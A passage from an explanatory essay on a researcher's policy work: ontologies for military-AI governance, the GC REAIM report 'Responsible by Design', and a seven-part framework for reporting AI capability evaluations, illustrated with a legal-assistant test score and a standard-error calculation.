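The first example also shows a difficulty in her article with Rodríguez. The article treated learning as essential to autonomy, so a weapon that selected and attacked people by fixed rules would be hard to classify under its definition. The article had also warned that insisting on an exact definition of autonomy before a ban would lead to inaction, whereas the note calls a precise taxonomy a basic requirement for effective rules. This change is smaller than it looks, because the note recommends developing technical standards and regulation in parallel.

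Prestes and his co-authors proposed a solution from Martínez's own field, the use of ontologies. In computer science, an ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, written so that a program can process it. Much of Martínez's Oxford research was about answering questions from ontologies. The note's main example is a standard from the engineering association IEEE, in which a robot is a kind of agent, an agent applies a plan, and a plan must satisfy norms. If somebody enters a surveillance drone as a robot, a program can infer that the drone's plans must satisfy norms.

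The three drew up a second diagram themselves, which links each military task to its goal, its legal requirements, the level of command and the agents responsible for the outcome. Officials could search records in this form for tasks that have no responsible agent.

They recommended basing debates on military AI on standards of this kind, developing new ontologies where the existing ones have gaps, and bringing the organisations that write standards into the talks. They also called for those organisations to share their results and for a central, trusted source of information. Brazil had already suggested in 2024 that the IEEE standard could help build confidence between states at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Edson Prestes, the note's first author, was recommending his own work, since he chaired the group that wrote the standard, according to the biographies from HCSS (2024).

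Ontologies can show negotiators exactly where they disagree, but governments may disagree because of their interests. A state that is developing an autonomous weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that excludes it, however precise the wording. According to the note, negotiators sometimes choose vague terms on purpose so that a rule can cover future technology.

GC REAIM published its report, *Responsible by Design*, on 24 September 2025. It sets out three guiding principles, five core recommendations, and guidance for states, armed forces and industry at each stage of a system's life. Its central demand is that developers design systems to comply with law and ethics from the earliest stage. The Australian Department of Defence (2025), one of whose officers was also in the expert group, notes that this demand applies to the institutions that use a system as well as to the technology.

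Early design matters. If the designers of a program that suggests targets show an officer only a confidence score and allow 20 seconds for a decision, the officer can't find out whether a suggested target is a school. An order to "exercise human judgement" once the system is in service would not supply the missing time or information.

The commissioners covered military uses of AI well beyond weapons, and they proposed red lines on AI's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. In his foreword, Yun quoted the UN Advisory Body's complaint that no existing document on AI governance was truly global or comprehensive, and said the commission wanted to help fill that gap.

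Like the UN body, the commission could not bind governments. In the outcome document of the 2026 REAIM summit, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, participants "take note" of the report and its recommendations. In diplomatic language, taking note of a report means acknowledging it without committing to follow it.

### Testing what AI systems can do

AI rules also depend on reliable tests of what a system can and can't do. Martínez co-wrote a June 2025 paper on these tests, known as capability evaluations. María Victoria Carro of the University of Genoa and UBA led the team of ten, which also included Gerardo Simari, Martínez's frequent co-author. Governments use test results to judge risks, but developers report them in such different ways that an outsider may struggle to compare two tests or spot what is missing.

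Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, divided an evaluation into seven parts, using terms that researchers already use. A regulator could turn them into a list of questions. Suppose a company reports that its AI legal assistant answers 92 per cent of test questions correctly:

| Part of the evaluation | What the regulator could ask |
|---|---|
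| Target | Which ability does the test measure, and for what purpose? |
| Task | Did the assistant choose from a list of answers or write its own? |
| System tested | Which version was it, and could it search the web? |
| Inputs | Where did the questions come from, and were any in the training data? |
| Judging | Who marked the answers, and by what criteria? |
| Measurement | What does the 92 per cent count, and how do other systems score? |
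| Analysis | Which questions did it get wrong, and could chance explain the result? |

The answers can change what the score means. An assistant that picks the right option from four may still be unable to draft a contract. If another AI model marked the test, it should come from a different model family, because models tend to give their own output higher marks. Regulators also need to distinguish the quality they care about, such as legal competence, from a measure of it, such as the percentage of correct answers. A company could train its model to raise that percentage without making it better at legal work.

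The role of chance is easy to underestimate. Suppose a rival assistant scores 88 per cent, 4 points below the first. If each took a separate test of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is about 4.2 percentage points. That is larger than the gap, so the regulator has little reason to think the first assistant is better. With 10,000 questions each, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap.

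Like the policy note on military AI, the framework is meant to help people agree on terms before they argue about substance. It is less ambitious than the note, since it describes existing practice without ranking methods or prescribing an order of work. Carro and her co-authors tried it out on three published papers. They suggest that it could become the basis of a searchable, regularly updated collection of evaluations, in which a regulator could look up how other testers had dealt with a problem such as leaked test questions.

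A company could answer all seven sets of questions and still have run a poor test, because the framework has no pass mark and no list of weaknesses that should disqualify a result. It also leaves out studies of what happens once people start using a system. If lawyers stopped checking the assistant's work because it was usually right, the remaining 8 per cent of errors could reach their clients, and a regulator would have to observe the lawyers to find that out.
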